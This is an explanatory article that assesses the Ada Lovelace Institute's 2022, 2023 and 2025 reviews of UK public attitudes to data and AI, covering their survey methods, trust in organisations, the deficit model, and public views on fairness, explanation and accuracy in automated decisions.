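# The Ada Lovelace Institute's evidence reviews of public attitudes to data and AI

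## What the reviews are and how they were made

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people, and advises governments on regulating them. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 with several partner organisations and funds it. Mark Say, managing editor of the news site UKAuthority, describes the Institute's mission as ensuring that data and AI work for people and society. Much of its work concerns public opinion. It runs its own surveys and citizens' juries, and has three times summarised a body of opinion research for policymakers.

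Two of these summaries are rapid evidence reviews, which survey existing studies more quickly and selectively than a systematic review does. *Who cares what the public think?* (2022) covers UK attitudes to regulating data and data-driven technologies, and *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) covers attitudes to AI. A June 2025 synthesis covers AI in the public sector and uses only the Institute's own research.

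### Authors, occasions and readers

Aidan Peppin wrote the 2022 review, which the Institute published on 5 May. It was prompted by "Data: A New Direction", a government consultation in autumn 2021 on how far the UK's data rules should permit data use and how far they should protect people's rights. Peppin asked what the UK public thinks about data regulation, and wrote for the officials who would turn the consultation into policy. Academics, policy staff and civil society groups had discussed a draft at an online roundtable on 31 March.

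Octavia Field Reid, Anna Colom and Roshni Modhvadia wrote the 2023 review to find out what existing evidence shows about people's views on AI and how policymakers can involve the public in decisions about it. Policymakers are again the main intended readers, though the introduction also has advice for developers and researchers. The review came out on 26 October, days before the AI Safety Summit, where the UK government hosted other governments and AI companies to discuss the risks of "frontier AI", the most capable models.

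The evidence fits that occasion loosely. Most of the studies are about uses such as facial recognition, medical diagnosis or recruitment. The passage on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, relies on a single qualitative study by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body. Field Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the studies did not necessarily ask about "safety". They reply that the word has no agreed definition, and that people's experience of AI already in use should inform what it means.

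In *License to build*, Imogen Parker (2025), an associate director at the Institute, introduced the 2025 synthesis on 24 June, the day it was published. Parker addressed it to people who make policy for public services or work in them, and described it as a synthesis of the Institute's own work.

In both reviews, what people "expect" means what they feel is necessary, not what they predict. Someone can expect a company to be open about its use of data while feeling sure that it won't be. The 2023 review uses "the public" to mean citizens and residents, as distinct from companies, policy professionals and civil society organisations. It gives the term a plural verb ("the public think") as a reminder that society contains many publics with unequal power. It defines AI broadly, as technology that does tasks people commonly think require human intelligence. It also counts attitudes to data as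 relevant to attitudes to AI, so it could reuse much of what the Institute had collected the year before.

### How the Institute chose the studies

For the 2022 review, Peppin drew nearly 40 studies from research the Institute already had, which its staff had used to form policy positions and respond to government consultations. Peppin calls the result a "curated overview" of credible research relevant to current debates on data, and cites urgency as the reason for not attempting an exhaustive search. All the studies concern the UK, at least in part. The oldest dates from 2014, but the great majority date from 2018 or later, because Peppin judged that people's attitudes had been changed by the Cambridge Analytica scandal (over the harvesting of Facebook users' data for political campaigns), the growth of the large technology companies and the pandemic. Peppin arranged the studies under five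 findings, each with a list of evidence and a note on what research had not yet answered.

The procedure for the 2023 review had more steps. The authors ran keyword searches online and added the Institute's own research with the public. They also considered recent studies that the searches had missed but that had reached them through professional networks. They assessed the studies for quality and relevance, and kept those whose methods gave them confidence. Finally, they grouped topics that recurred across the studies into themes, and organised the themes into findings worded for policy professionals. The review covers 30 studies: 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six studies using interviews or focus groups, and one peer-research study.

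The 2025 synthesis draws on the Institute's own research, not a literature search. Parker counts four surveys with around 16,000 respondents and qualitative studies with 400 participants.

### What each kind of study can show

In a representative survey, a sample that mirrors the population answers the same set of questions, mostly by choosing from fixed options. The results can show how common a view is, how groups differ and, if researchers repeat the survey, whether opinion is changing. Surveys are a poor way to find out why people hold a view, and they record immediate reactions, some of them to technologies respondents have barely thought about.

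Focus groups and in-depth interviews help explain why people hold the views they do. In focus groups for the CDEI in 2021, for example, researchers took participants through 12 cases of data use and learned what made some more acceptable than others. A study like this can show which considerations people weigh and how they trade them off, but it has too few participants to show how many people in the country would agree.

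In a public deliberation, such as a citizens' jury, organisers usually pick participants at random so that the group reflects the diversity of the population. They then give participants balanced evidence, access to experts and time to debate. The Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council, which considered technologies such as facial recognition, made 30 recommendations. The method shows what a varied group of people concludes after studying a question, but not what the population thinks now, because participants end up knowing far more than other people do. What they know also depends partly on who briefed them.

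Co-designed research lets participants help decide what to study and how. It is good at finding problems that a professional researcher might not think to ask about. The one peer-research study in the 2023 review, the Institute's own work on inequalities in digital health services, is of this type.

Field Reid and colleagues also grade the methods by how much influence participants have. They put surveys, interviews and focus groups at "consultation", and deliberation and co-design higher, provided that decision-makers act on the results. The grades don't reflect how accurately a method measures opinion, so even a well-run survey with a good sample ranks at the bottom.

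### A worked example: the Ada–Turing survey

The Institute's largest contribution to the evidence is a survey it runs with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Their *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first wave, which covered over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. The research organisation NatCen carried out the second wave across the UK in November 2024, with a sample of 3,513 adults according to Elizabeth Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI*. The Institute often calls the waves the 2023 and 2025 surveys, after the years they were published. The two waves account for nearly half of the 16,000 respondents behind the 2025 synthesis.

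Both waves used random probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Many online polls instead recruit volunteers and adjust the results afterwards, but those volunteers may still think differently from everyone else. With a random sample, researchers can calculate the likely error. For a simple random sample of 4,000 and an answer chosen by half the respondents, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000), or about 1.5 percentage points either way. Weighting usually widens this margin somewhat.

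Modhvadia writes in *How do people feel about AI?*, a training presentation on the two datasets, that earlier research tended to concentrate on AI in general, or on a few familiar cases such as self-driving cars, and to treat it as either helpful or harmful. In the Ada–Turing survey, respondents instead report their awareness and experience of specific uses of AI, how beneficial and how concerning they find each one, and which advantages and disadvantages matter most. Because benefit and concern are separate questions, a person can rate the same technology high on both. Further questions cover regulation and trust in institutions.

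The first wave of the survey covered 17 uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports the second wave, which covered six of those uses and two that had appeared since. The survey can therefore track opinion on six uses at most, and the population changed slightly between waves because the second sample included Northern Ireland.

By the same arithmetic, the margin of error would be nearly 8 points either way for a group that makes up 4% of the population, or about 160 of 4,000 respondents. The 2023 review acknowledges that, for this reason, the first wave could support few conclusions about Black or Asian people separately, although some of the technologies may affect them disproportionately. Enlarging the national sample reduces the margin only slowly, so researchers have to recruit extra respondents from the group or study it by other methods.

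### How far the selection can be trusted

In a systematic review, researchers set out their search terms, databases and criteria, and account for the studies they rejected, so that another team could repeat the review. Neither of the Institute's reviews contains a search log or a list of excluded studies. The 2023 review refers to criteria that gave "a high level of confidence" in the research, but doesn't list them. A reader can check whether a cited study supports the sentence it is attached to, but will find it much harder to establish whether the Institute left out studies with contrary findings.

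Selective reviews are fairly common in this field. GovAI, which researches AI governance, has also produced a non-systematic review of opinion studies. The University of Sheffield's 2020 literature review, by Helen Kennedy and colleagues, is a more demanding comparison. Peppin describes it as comprehensive and uses it to justify the 2022 review. Kennedy and colleagues found that attitudes to data depend so heavily on context that a single study is unlikely to settle many questions, and they advised policymakers to read across academic disciplines, policy areas and the third sector. Peppin's review covers those kinds of source, but only includes studies that the Institute had already used.

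This starting point matters more than the missing log. If an organisation collects the studies that informed its policy positions, the collection will probably agree with those positions, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The 2023 review is less open to this objection because it included a new search.

The Institute's own work also recurs throughout both reviews. Ten of the 48 entries of evidence in the 2022 review, a modest share, rest wholly or partly on research that the Institute conducted or helped to conduct. The overlap is more awkward in places in the 2023 review. It cites four sources for the statement that the public demand regulation of data and AI. Three are the Institute's, and one of those is the 2022 review, which had already drawn on the other three sources, so the four citations provide only three pieces of support. Online focus groups with only 22 people,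 run by the consumer organisation Which?, also appear under three of the five findings in the 2022 review.

The number of studies using each method is also limited evidence, because the sample was selective and the numbers partly reflect what Field Reid and colleagues found and chose to keep. They suggest that the smaller number of deliberative studies, nine compared with 14 surveys, may indicate a need for more in-depth engagement.

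The 2022 review seems inconsistent about whether some kinds of evidence are better than others. In the notes, Peppin places "no hierarchy" on the value of any method, but the conclusion on the previous page describes informed and reasoned views, of the sort that deliberation produces, as "of more value" to policymaking than survey responses. A charitable reader could reconcile the passages by treating all methods as equally welcome evidence of what people think, and deliberation as better suited to questions of value, such as what counts as a public benefit. But the review exists to inform policymaking, so a ranking by value to policymaking still matters. That ranking is also disputable, because a minister who wants to know whether a data scheme will provoke mass opt-outs needs the views of people who have not deliberated with experts. The 2023 review reuses much of the note on methods but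 omits the sentence about hierarchy.

Much of the 2022 evidence comes from bodies with no stake in the Institute's positions, including the data protection regulator and a bank, and Peppin included results that fit poorly with the argument for stronger rules. In one government survey, 31% agreed that regulation of the digital sector was enough to protect their interests and 30% disagreed. The Institute is also open about gaps in its evidence. Peppin warns that some surveys reached too few people from marginalised groups, such as those without internet access. The 2023 authors state that their evidence comes largely from the UK and other English-speaking countries, and that an organisation based in Britain may struggle to find research from elsewhere.

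Named readers also commented on drafts of both reviews, though most had ties to the Institute or to the research being reviewed. Kennedy and two CDEI staff read the 2022 draft. Research from Kennedy's Living With Data project appears under four of that review's five findings, and CDEI research appears under all five. Such readers are well placed to catch a misreported result, but less likely to object that the review relies on the wrong studies. The readers of the 2023 draft were Reema Patel, who had co-written the Institute's report on the Citizens' Biometrics Council; Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture, who sat on the Institute's Oversight Board; and Jack Stilgoe, a professor working with the research programme Responsible AI UK, who had no evident tie of this kind.

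## When and why people trust uses of data and AI

The Institute's main finding about trust is that people accept a technology in one setting and reject it in another, depending on what it is for, who runs it and gains from it, and what safeguards apply. Someone might welcome facial recognition when police are looking for a kidnapper, but object when a supermarket uses it to follow customers around the shop, or when nobody checks what the police do with the images.

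Many of the studies behind this finding measure support, perceived benefit, comfort or willingness to share data, rather than trust directly. The reviews treat all the results as evidence on one question. That is good enough for a broad picture, but readers often can't compare percentages from different surveys as a result.

### What the technology is for

The 2022 review reports that support for facial recognition varied widely by use in the Institute's 2019 survey. Police use in criminal investigations had 70% support, unlocking smartphones 54% and use in airports 50%. Only 7% supported tracking shoppers' behaviour in supermarkets, 6% monitoring pupils' expressions in schools and 4% use in hiring.

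Peppin concludes that uses with a clear public benefit get more support. That fits the highest and lowest scores better than those in the middle, since unlocking a phone mainly benefits its owner and still scored slightly higher than airports. Participants in the CDEI's 2021 focus groups were most supportive when society clearly gained and when they could see an obvious link between the data and the purpose. It is hard to see what a face reveals about a job applicant, which may be partly why hiring came last.

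Even the 70% support for police use was conditional. The Institute understood it to assume appropriate safeguards, and 55% of respondents wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances. People who rejected face scanning in supermarkets may have disliked the purpose or the company, and the survey can't show which because it matched each use with its own operator.

The Ada–Turing survey covered a much wider range of technologies. In the first wave, in late 2022, most respondents rated 11 of the 17 uses as somewhat or very beneficial. Detecting the risk of cancer from a scan came top with 88%, followed by facial recognition at borders (87%) and in policing (86%). More than half were concerned about six of the uses, above all driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%). Most people called virtual healthcare assistants beneficial, but 55% also found them concerning.

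The researchers subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating. The average was positive for ten uses, negative for five and close to zero for two. Rating a technology as beneficial is a weaker endorsement than supporting its use, because people can see its benefits and still not want it used. That may be why 86% called police facial recognition beneficial in 2022, but only 70% supported it in 2019.

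By the second wave, in November 2024, perceived benefit had hardly changed for the six uses covered in both waves. It was 86% for cancer detection and had risen to 91% for police facial recognition. Concern rose for all six uses, including from 44% to 59% for assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, from 48% to 58% for robotic care assistants and from 72% to 75% for driverless cars. Perceived benefit still comfortably outweighed concern for cancer detection and police facial recognition, but concern now slightly outweighed benefit for robotic care assistants.

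The Institute's summary oversimplifies this change a little. It says that benefit outweighed concern for five of the six uses in 2022 but only three in 2024. The five include welfare eligibility, which the first report described as evenly balanced and the body of the second report describes as already negative in 2022. The Institute also warns that the comparison is only indicative, because each wave surveyed different people and the second sample had a different make-up. These differences seem unlikely to explain all of the rise in concern about welfare, which is large, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the first fieldwork began, so nearly all the publicity about generative AI came between the waves.

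The uses new to the second wave included large language models such as ChatGPT, which 63% of respondents saw as beneficial and 47% as concerning. For mental health chatbots, which may run on the same kind of model, the figures were 36% and 63%. The gap is what one would expect if people judge AI more by what it is used for than by the technology behind it, though respondents may not have known about the connection.

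### Who runs it and who gains

In 2014 the pollster Ipsos MORI, working for the Royal Statistical Society, found what it called a "data trust deficit". People trusted the NHS and other public institutions most with data, and social media, technology and retail companies least. National and local government fell in between. Peppin argues that a similar deficit remained in 2022, citing the first wave of the CDEI's tracker survey. The table compares those figures with newer ones from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which now runs the tracker.

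| Organisation | Average trust in managing data, 2021 tracker, as quoted in the 2022 review | Trust to keep personal data safe, DSIT survey, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | 74% | 73% |
| Banks | 66% | 75% |
| Big technology companies | 46% | 35% |
| Government | 44% | 60% |
| Social media companies | 33% | 18% |

In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), the figure for social media companies is indeed 33%, averaged over several questions, such as whether people trust a company to improve its services with their data or to let them decide how it uses the data. A separate question covered general trust in an organisation to act in people's best interest. On that question, social media companies scored 36%, only slightly above their average. The difference was large for the NHS, which 89% trusted in general.

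DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the latest tracker report, first covers general trust, on which the NHS scored 85%, the government 38% and social media companies 33%. The NHS figure is not comparable with the 74% in the 2022 review, which measured trust in its use of data. General trust in the NHS had fallen by four points since 2021, and trust in it to use data effectively had fallen from 78% to 73% in one year. The government's scores on the five data questions average 44%, the same as the figure Peppin quoted, after a dip to about 40% in 2023.

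The right-hand column comes from a different survey. DSIT (2026) questioned 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and asked only about keeping data safe, so the columns don't show a trend. Some of the government's apparent gain may be due to wording, since the newer survey refers to "government departments". Levels of trust vary a lot with such choices. In the Living With Data survey, only 5% trusted social media companies on all three of its tests (keeping data safe, handling it responsibly and being open about it), and in a poll by the Open Data Institute the figure was 2%. The order of the organisations is much more stable, with the NHS near the top and social media companies at or near the bottom.

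Motive seems to explain much of this order. In research led by Imperial College London, the more commercial the recipient's purpose was, the less willing people were to share anonymised health data. In a 2020 survey by the research organisation Doteveryone, only 19% agreed that technology companies design products with users' best interests in mind. In the 2024 Ada–Turing fieldwork, 83% were concerned about the public sector sharing people's data with private firms to train AI.

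Some of this suspicion extends to AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* (2026) found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Distrust of business also depends on what the data is used for. DSIT found that 54% were comfortable with businesses using data to uncover patterns and trends, compared with 75% for public sector organisations. When the purpose was making better decisions and delivering services, the gap almost disappeared (77% and 79%).

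Researchers need an experiment to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the purpose. In the 2021 tracker, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation showed each respondent six pairs of invented scenarios and asked which scenario in each pair would make them more willing to share data. The organisation, data, purpose and rules varied at random. People chose scenarios with the NHS 69% of the time, compared with 42% for big technology companies and 36% for social media companies. The organisation made more difference than any other feature. Most purposes hardly mattered, though targeted advertising made people less willing to share.

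DSIT ran a new version in 2024, in which one organisation shared data and another received it. The two organisations together accounted for over 70% of people's choices, the safeguards for 15% and the purpose for 12%.

The purposes in the experiments were vague, so that they would make sense for any organisation, and DSIT accepts that more specific ones might have mattered more. This could explain the apparent contradiction with the 2019 facial recognition survey, where support ranged from 70% to 4% depending on the use. The meaning of a vague purpose also depends on the organisation, since "new products" suggests treatments if they come from the NHS, and perhaps another app if they come from a social media company. The 2019 survey described specific uses but gave each a different operator, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Together, the studies suggest that people judge the use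 and the operator in combination, and that when the use is unclear they go by who is running it.

### What safeguards apply

The experiments also give some idea of how much safeguards matter to people. In the 2021 version, people preferred strict rules on the use of data to looser ones, and were much less willing to share data when there were no rules. Still, safeguards accounted for 15% of choices in 2024, which is modest given how much weight the Institute puts on regulation.

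The percentage probably understates the role of safeguards, because people's trust in an organisation may include a belief about the rules it must follow. A survey for Deloitte and the think tank Reform, published in 2017–18, found that trust in the government's use of data was driven by the belief that the government uses data for the good of society and that this use is regulated. If people assume that the NHS keeps medical records under strict control, the effect measured for the NHS in the experiment includes the effect of that assumption.

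DSIT concludes, less convincingly, that people's comfort depends less on whether data is anonymised than on who collects or uses it. Half the respondents saw only scenarios with anonymised data, half saw only scenarios with identifiable data, and the two groups made similar choices. But respondents never had to choose between anonymised and identifiable data and couldn't refuse to share, so one group could have been far less comfortable than the other and still have picked the same organisations. In the 2021 experiment, the two kinds of data could appear in the same pair, and people did prefer data that didn't identify them.

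### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards an organisation or system, while trustworthiness is whether it deserves that trust. People can trust an app that sells their data without telling them, and they can refuse a medical test that works well and keeps their records safe.

The 2022 review bases one of its main recommendations on this distinction: policymakers should get organisations to behave in more trustworthy ways instead of trying to "build public trust". Peppin agrees that trust matters, since without it a data scheme lacks legitimacy and may provoke a backlash, but objects that campaigns to build trust often put the burden on the public to be more trusting and leave the practices that worried people unchanged. Policy and legislation should therefore encourage better practice among those who hold the data, and the ultimate goal of "widespread public trust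 in data use" should follow from that.

People can trust an organisation with their data and still object to a particular use of it. The NHS is among the organisations people trust most with data, yet a scheme to collect patient records from GPs in England failed. The authorities put it on hold in 2021 as huge numbers of people opted out. More goodwill towards the NHS probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

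The weakest part of the argument is the prediction that better practice will lead to trust. Surveys measure whether people trust an organisation, not whether it deserves that trust, and Peppin cites no study that tracked trust before and after an organisation changed its practices. The review acknowledges that its evidence doesn't show how to create a trustworthy system. People also have to find out that practice has improved, but in the second Ada–Turing wave, only 18% had even heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits. The recommendation doesn't depend entirely on the prediction, though, because protecting people from the misuse of their data is worthwhile even if surveys never show a rise in trust.

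### Whether knowing more makes people more trusting

Peppin rejects what researchers call the deficit model, the idea that people object to a technology because they know too little about it, mainly on the basis of two surveys and a set of public deliberations. Campaigns to build trust are often based on this idea. If it were right, explaining the benefits of data and AI would be the obvious way to win support.

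Of the four groups of respondents in the Living With Data survey, the best-informed were the most likely to be critical of how organisations use data, and the moderately well-informed tended to be cautious. The Me and My Big Data project compared people by data literacy, meaning their knowledge and understanding of data. Among those with the lowest literacy, 71% were uncomfortable with organisations sharing their data with third parties, compared with 74% of people just above average and 66% of those well above it. In deliberations on biometrics, location data and health data, participants recognised more of the benefits as they learned, but they kept their concerns about harm.

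Concern isn't simply ignorance, since two-thirds of the most data-literate people share the supposedly ignorant objection. The finding is much weaker evidence that learning makes people more critical, because Living With Data compared different people at one time, and those who already distrust companies may read more about what companies do with data. Peppin rightly criticises defenders of the deficit model for mistaking correlation for cause, but the review then takes the Living With Data result to suggest that greater awareness doesn't produce trust. The project's researchers asked for more analysis of how the two are related.

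Discomfort doesn't rise steadily with literacy either. It goes up by three points and then down by eight, leaving the most literate group the least uncomfortable of the three. Some other results in this part of the review also give some support to the deficit model. According to Lloyds Bank, 74% of people with low digital engagement worried about entering personal details online, compared with 58% of those with very high engagement. But as the review points out for a similar result from Oxford, such figures reflect how much people use the internet, which is different from what they know about data.

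The deliberations are better evidence because they follow the same people as they learn. They show that concern can survive a good deal of information, so a leaflet is unlikely to remove it. But they have no comparison group, and their briefings cover risks as well as benefits, so they don't show that information has no effect on support.

Administrative Data Research UK, which gives researchers access to public sector data, reviewed the literature in 2020 and reported that in several studies people became more accepting of data use after hearing about data protection and governance. Peppin cites this as evidence for regulation but doesn't mention it in the later discussion of the deficit model. The result is compatible with that discussion's finding as worded, which is that raising awareness of the *benefits* of data won't increase trust, but it conflicts with the broader idea that information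 doesn't help. People may care more about who oversees the use of data than about how useful the data will be.

The Institute's surveys on AI also found mixed results. In the 2022 wave, people who had heard of a technology were more likely to see it as beneficial on balance for seven uses, including cancer detection and care robots, but more likely to see it as harmful on balance for the two kinds of targeted advertising. In 2024, people who had heard of a technology viewed it more favourably for every use except police facial recognition and large language models, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and other differences. Yet graduates viewed most of the technologies less favourably than other people did. Having heard of something, feeling informed about it and having a degree are evidently different things, and none measures understanding very well.

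The 2023 review reports that awareness, education and information go with more concern about some technologies, but leaves out the seven uses where awareness went with a better opinion. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that Americans who had heard a lot about AI were 16 points more likely to be mainly concerned in 2023 than in December 2022. That finding shows that well-informed people became more worried over time, but not that they were more worried than other people.

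### The case for building trust

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, takes the opposite view of what policymakers should do. In 2025 it argued for building public trust to speed up the adoption of AI. On this view, low trust is mainly an obstacle, and delay also harms people, such as patients whose cancer AI would have caught earlier. Ministers have spoken in similar terms. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". The Ada Lovelace Institute quotes this passage in its report on the second wave.

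The 2024 results on awareness give this view some support, since people who had heard of a technology mostly viewed it more favourably. But the causation is as uncertain here as it was for Living With Data, because enthusiasts may be more likely to notice news about AI. There is also a practical argument for building trust, which is that good safeguards can't reassure people who have never heard of them, so someone has to explain them. The Institute could accept that argument. The disagreement is over cases where people are right to be suspicious. A government that judges its success by adoption has a reason to persuade them to trust the system, while the Institute wants it to fix the system first.

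It is also unclear how much adoption depends on trust. In the 2021 tracker, social media companies had the lowest scores, yet most respondents used social media most days. The researchers wondered whether people had resigned themselves to sharing data in exchange for the service. Generative AI may be following the same pattern. DSIT found that by the winter of 2025–26, 59% of adults had used it in the previous three months, while 74% were concerned that AI might produce inaccurate information.

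## Fairness, explanation and accountability in automated decisions

In BritainThinks' *AI Governance* (2022), a study for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 41 people discussed several uses of AI over three weeks. In one scenario, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has an AI system that searches tax records and other information for signs of fraud and flags suspicious cases to investigators. According to Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration*, HMRC apparently already uses AI to assess risk when people file their returns, and there is no public list of the processes that involve it.

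An honest taxpayer whom the system flags might have any of four complaints. The system may make more mistakes about their ethnic group than about others. It may have missed something unusual but innocent, such as an illness that halved their income for a year. HMRC may be unable to tell them why it flagged them. There may be nobody with both the power and the duty to clear their name. These complaints reflect demands for fair outcomes between groups, attention to individual circumstances, an explanation, and accountability.

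The reviews often don't separate the demands for fairness, explanation and accountability. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 review, for example, Field Reid and colleagues write that people want to understand AI decisions "for reasons relating to fairness and accountability". The demands are linked, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But HMRC could meet one and fail the others, for example by giving every flagged taxpayer a clear and truthful explanation while the system kept flagging one group too often.

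### Fair outcomes between groups

To meet this demand, HMRC would have to measure how often the system flags honest people in each group and correct any large difference. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest taxpayers in one ethnic group and 3% in another, honest people in the second group would be three times as likely to face an unjustified investigation. The overall accuracy figure might not show this, especially if the second group were small.

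Much of the Institute's evidence on bias comes from its Citizens' Biometrics Council, a public deliberation that began in 2020. Fifty members of the public considered what is or isn't OK in the use of biometrics and made 30 recommendations (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Public Participation & Research*). *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) addresses these to government, policymakers and technology developers. Six of them concern bias, discrimination and accuracy. Members wanted developers to make sure a technology is accurate before anyone deploys it, to remove bias from it and to take it through an ethics committee.

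One member, a young Black man, asked whether the technology would incorporate the stigma attached to his background, and whether the people using it would hold the same stigma. Developers can reduce the first problem by making facial recognition more accurate for darker skin. The second would remain even if the system never made a mistake. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Countermeasures* (2022) that discrimination can also come from how people use a technology, for example to over-police marginalised communities. Likewise, HMRC could take a system with equal error rates across ethnic groups and run it mainly on trades in which one group is concentrated.

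Unequal access can also cause unfairness. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, consulted the Council again in November 2022. This work led to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). Members thought that biometrics could make services more accessible, but feared that relying too much on badly designed systems would create barriers for disabled or digitally excluded people.

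Jurors in the Institute's citizens' juries on data in pandemics had similar worries, and were also concerned that authorities might later use data from a health crisis to profile or target particular groups. The red line in the 2023 review is that data-driven systems should not worsen inequality or create a "two-tiered society". The review's text attributes this to the biometrics study, but its footnote cites the pandemic juries. In the tax case, a two-tiered system would let people with an accountant and a good internet connection clear up a false flag in an afternoon, while others could not find the right form.

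Researchers in the BritainThinks study asked participants which facts about a person an AI system could fairly use. For a supermarket's recruitment system, 38 of the 41 accepted skills and experience, while 33 rejected ethnicity. But leaving ethnicity out doesn't guarantee fair outcomes, because other information can stand in for it. HMRC would also need data on ethnicity to check whether its system flags some groups more often.

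In the second wave of the Ada–Turing survey, in 2024, 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the general public. The researchers recruited extra people from both groups, aiming for at least 380 from each. They got 433 Asian respondents but only 198 Black respondents, even after inviting every Black member of the survey panel. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the differences from the general public. The difference is 18 points for Black respondents, with a margin of error of about 7 points before weighting, and 13 points for Asian respondents, with a margin of about 5.

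Black and Asian respondents were also more likely to worry that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations. The survey report's summary puts the figures at 66% of Black and 62% of Asian people, while its main text puts them at 62% and 61%, compared with 54% of the public as a whole.

These respondents were not warier of AI in general. In both groups, 80% saw large language models as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public, and Asian respondents were less concerned than average about robotic care assistants. But Black respondents were more concerned about the use of AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits (71%, against 59%). The pattern suggests particular unease about systems that the state can use to accuse people or refuse them something. A tax fraud detector would be such a system, but the survey had no question about tax, and its results can't show whether people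 were thinking of faulty technology or of the officials who use it.

### Attention to individual circumstances

A system with the same error rate for every group can still be wrong about an individual. In 2024, 60% of respondents were concerned that AI would fail to account for individual differences when assessing welfare eligibility, and 59% said the same of loans. The 2023 review describes workshops that Allison Woodruff and colleagues held in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, where participants thought AI was unsuited to considering extenuating circumstances, showing leniency after a catastrophe or "giving people a chance".

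For the tax system, this would mean that an investigator hears the person's account before HMRC imposes any penalty, and can set the flag aside. That takes time, and it may conflict with fairness between groups, because investigators with discretion can be kinder to some people than to others. The public is aware of this problem. Participants in the BritainThinks study saw AI as a way to remove human bias from decisions, and 44% of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey thought one benefit of using AI to assess loans was that it would be less likely to discriminate. HMRC could reduce the conflict by recording when investigators overrule the system and checking whether some groups benefit more than others.

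### Explanation and accuracy

Participants who discussed the tax scenario wanted to know what information from outside the tax record had marked someone as a risk. One wanted the criteria in order to "clear my name". To do that, a taxpayer would need to know the specific error, such as a link to a property they had never owned, and not just how the system works in general. But HMRC would have a reason to keep some criteria secret, since fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

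Requiring explanations may also reduce accuracy, because the most accurate systems are sometimes too complex for anyone to explain. Suppose that 100,000 people file tax returns and 99,000 of them are honest. A complex system that wrongly flags 2% of the honest people would flag 1,980. If HMRC chose a simpler system that it could explain, and that system wrongly flagged 5%, it would flag 4,950. Almost 3,000 more innocent people would come under suspicion, but everyone flagged could find out why.

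Field Reid and colleagues claim that it is important for people to understand AI decisions, even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The first wave of the Ada–Turing survey seems to support this. The researchers told respondents that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than humans but can't always explain their decisions, and asked them to choose one of four statements. Only 10% put accuracy first. Another 26% thought AI systems should explain their decisions in some circumstances, even if that makes the decisions less accurate, and 22% thought they always should. The largest group, 31%, wanted humans to make all the decisions and explain them. In 2024, 8% put accuracy first and 37% wanted humans to make the decisions.

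Support for putting explanation ahead of accuracy is weaker than it looks. The 26% who wanted explanations in some circumstances may prefer accuracy in others, such as cancer scans. Those who wanted human decision-makers may have been rejecting automation rather than weighing accuracy against explanation. Only the remaining 22% clearly accepted less accurate decisions in every case, and nobody told them how much less accurate the decisions might be.

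Two of the papers the 2023 review cites for its claim also contain some evidence against it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated how important it was that they could understand an AI system, assuming it performed accurately. The average rating in representative samples from both countries was about 3.7 out of 5, and ratings were higher when more was at stake.

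In two further studies, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. The uses included allocating vaccines, reviewing insurance claims and hiring. On average, participants leaned slightly towards accuracy. The published statistics imply that the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many participants must have leaned towards explainability.

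van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. After hearing from expert witnesses, jurors chose between three systems in each of four scenarios. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
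|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Question wording probably explains much of the difference between the Ada–Turing results and the slider studies. The slider had no option for a human decision-maker, and one end of it was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which would be useless even if it were easy to explain. Nussberger and colleagues also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that this may have made accuracy more attractive.

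The stakes of a decision explain much less. Higher stakes moved people slightly further towards accuracy on the slider, but the effect was tiny in the larger of the two studies. The jurors also voted in opposite directions on kidney transplants and criminal justice, though both involve serious decisions.

The setting fits the jurors' votes better. Jurors thought patients mainly needed the right diagnosis or a suitable kidney, whereas a rejected job applicant could learn from an explanation, and there might be no single best candidate for a system to identify. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge unfair decisions. But van der Veer and colleagues point out that the witnesses also differed. A kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke on the healthcare scenarios, while recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use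 the systems, spoke on the others. The jurors may therefore have heard a more personal case for accuracy in healthcare.

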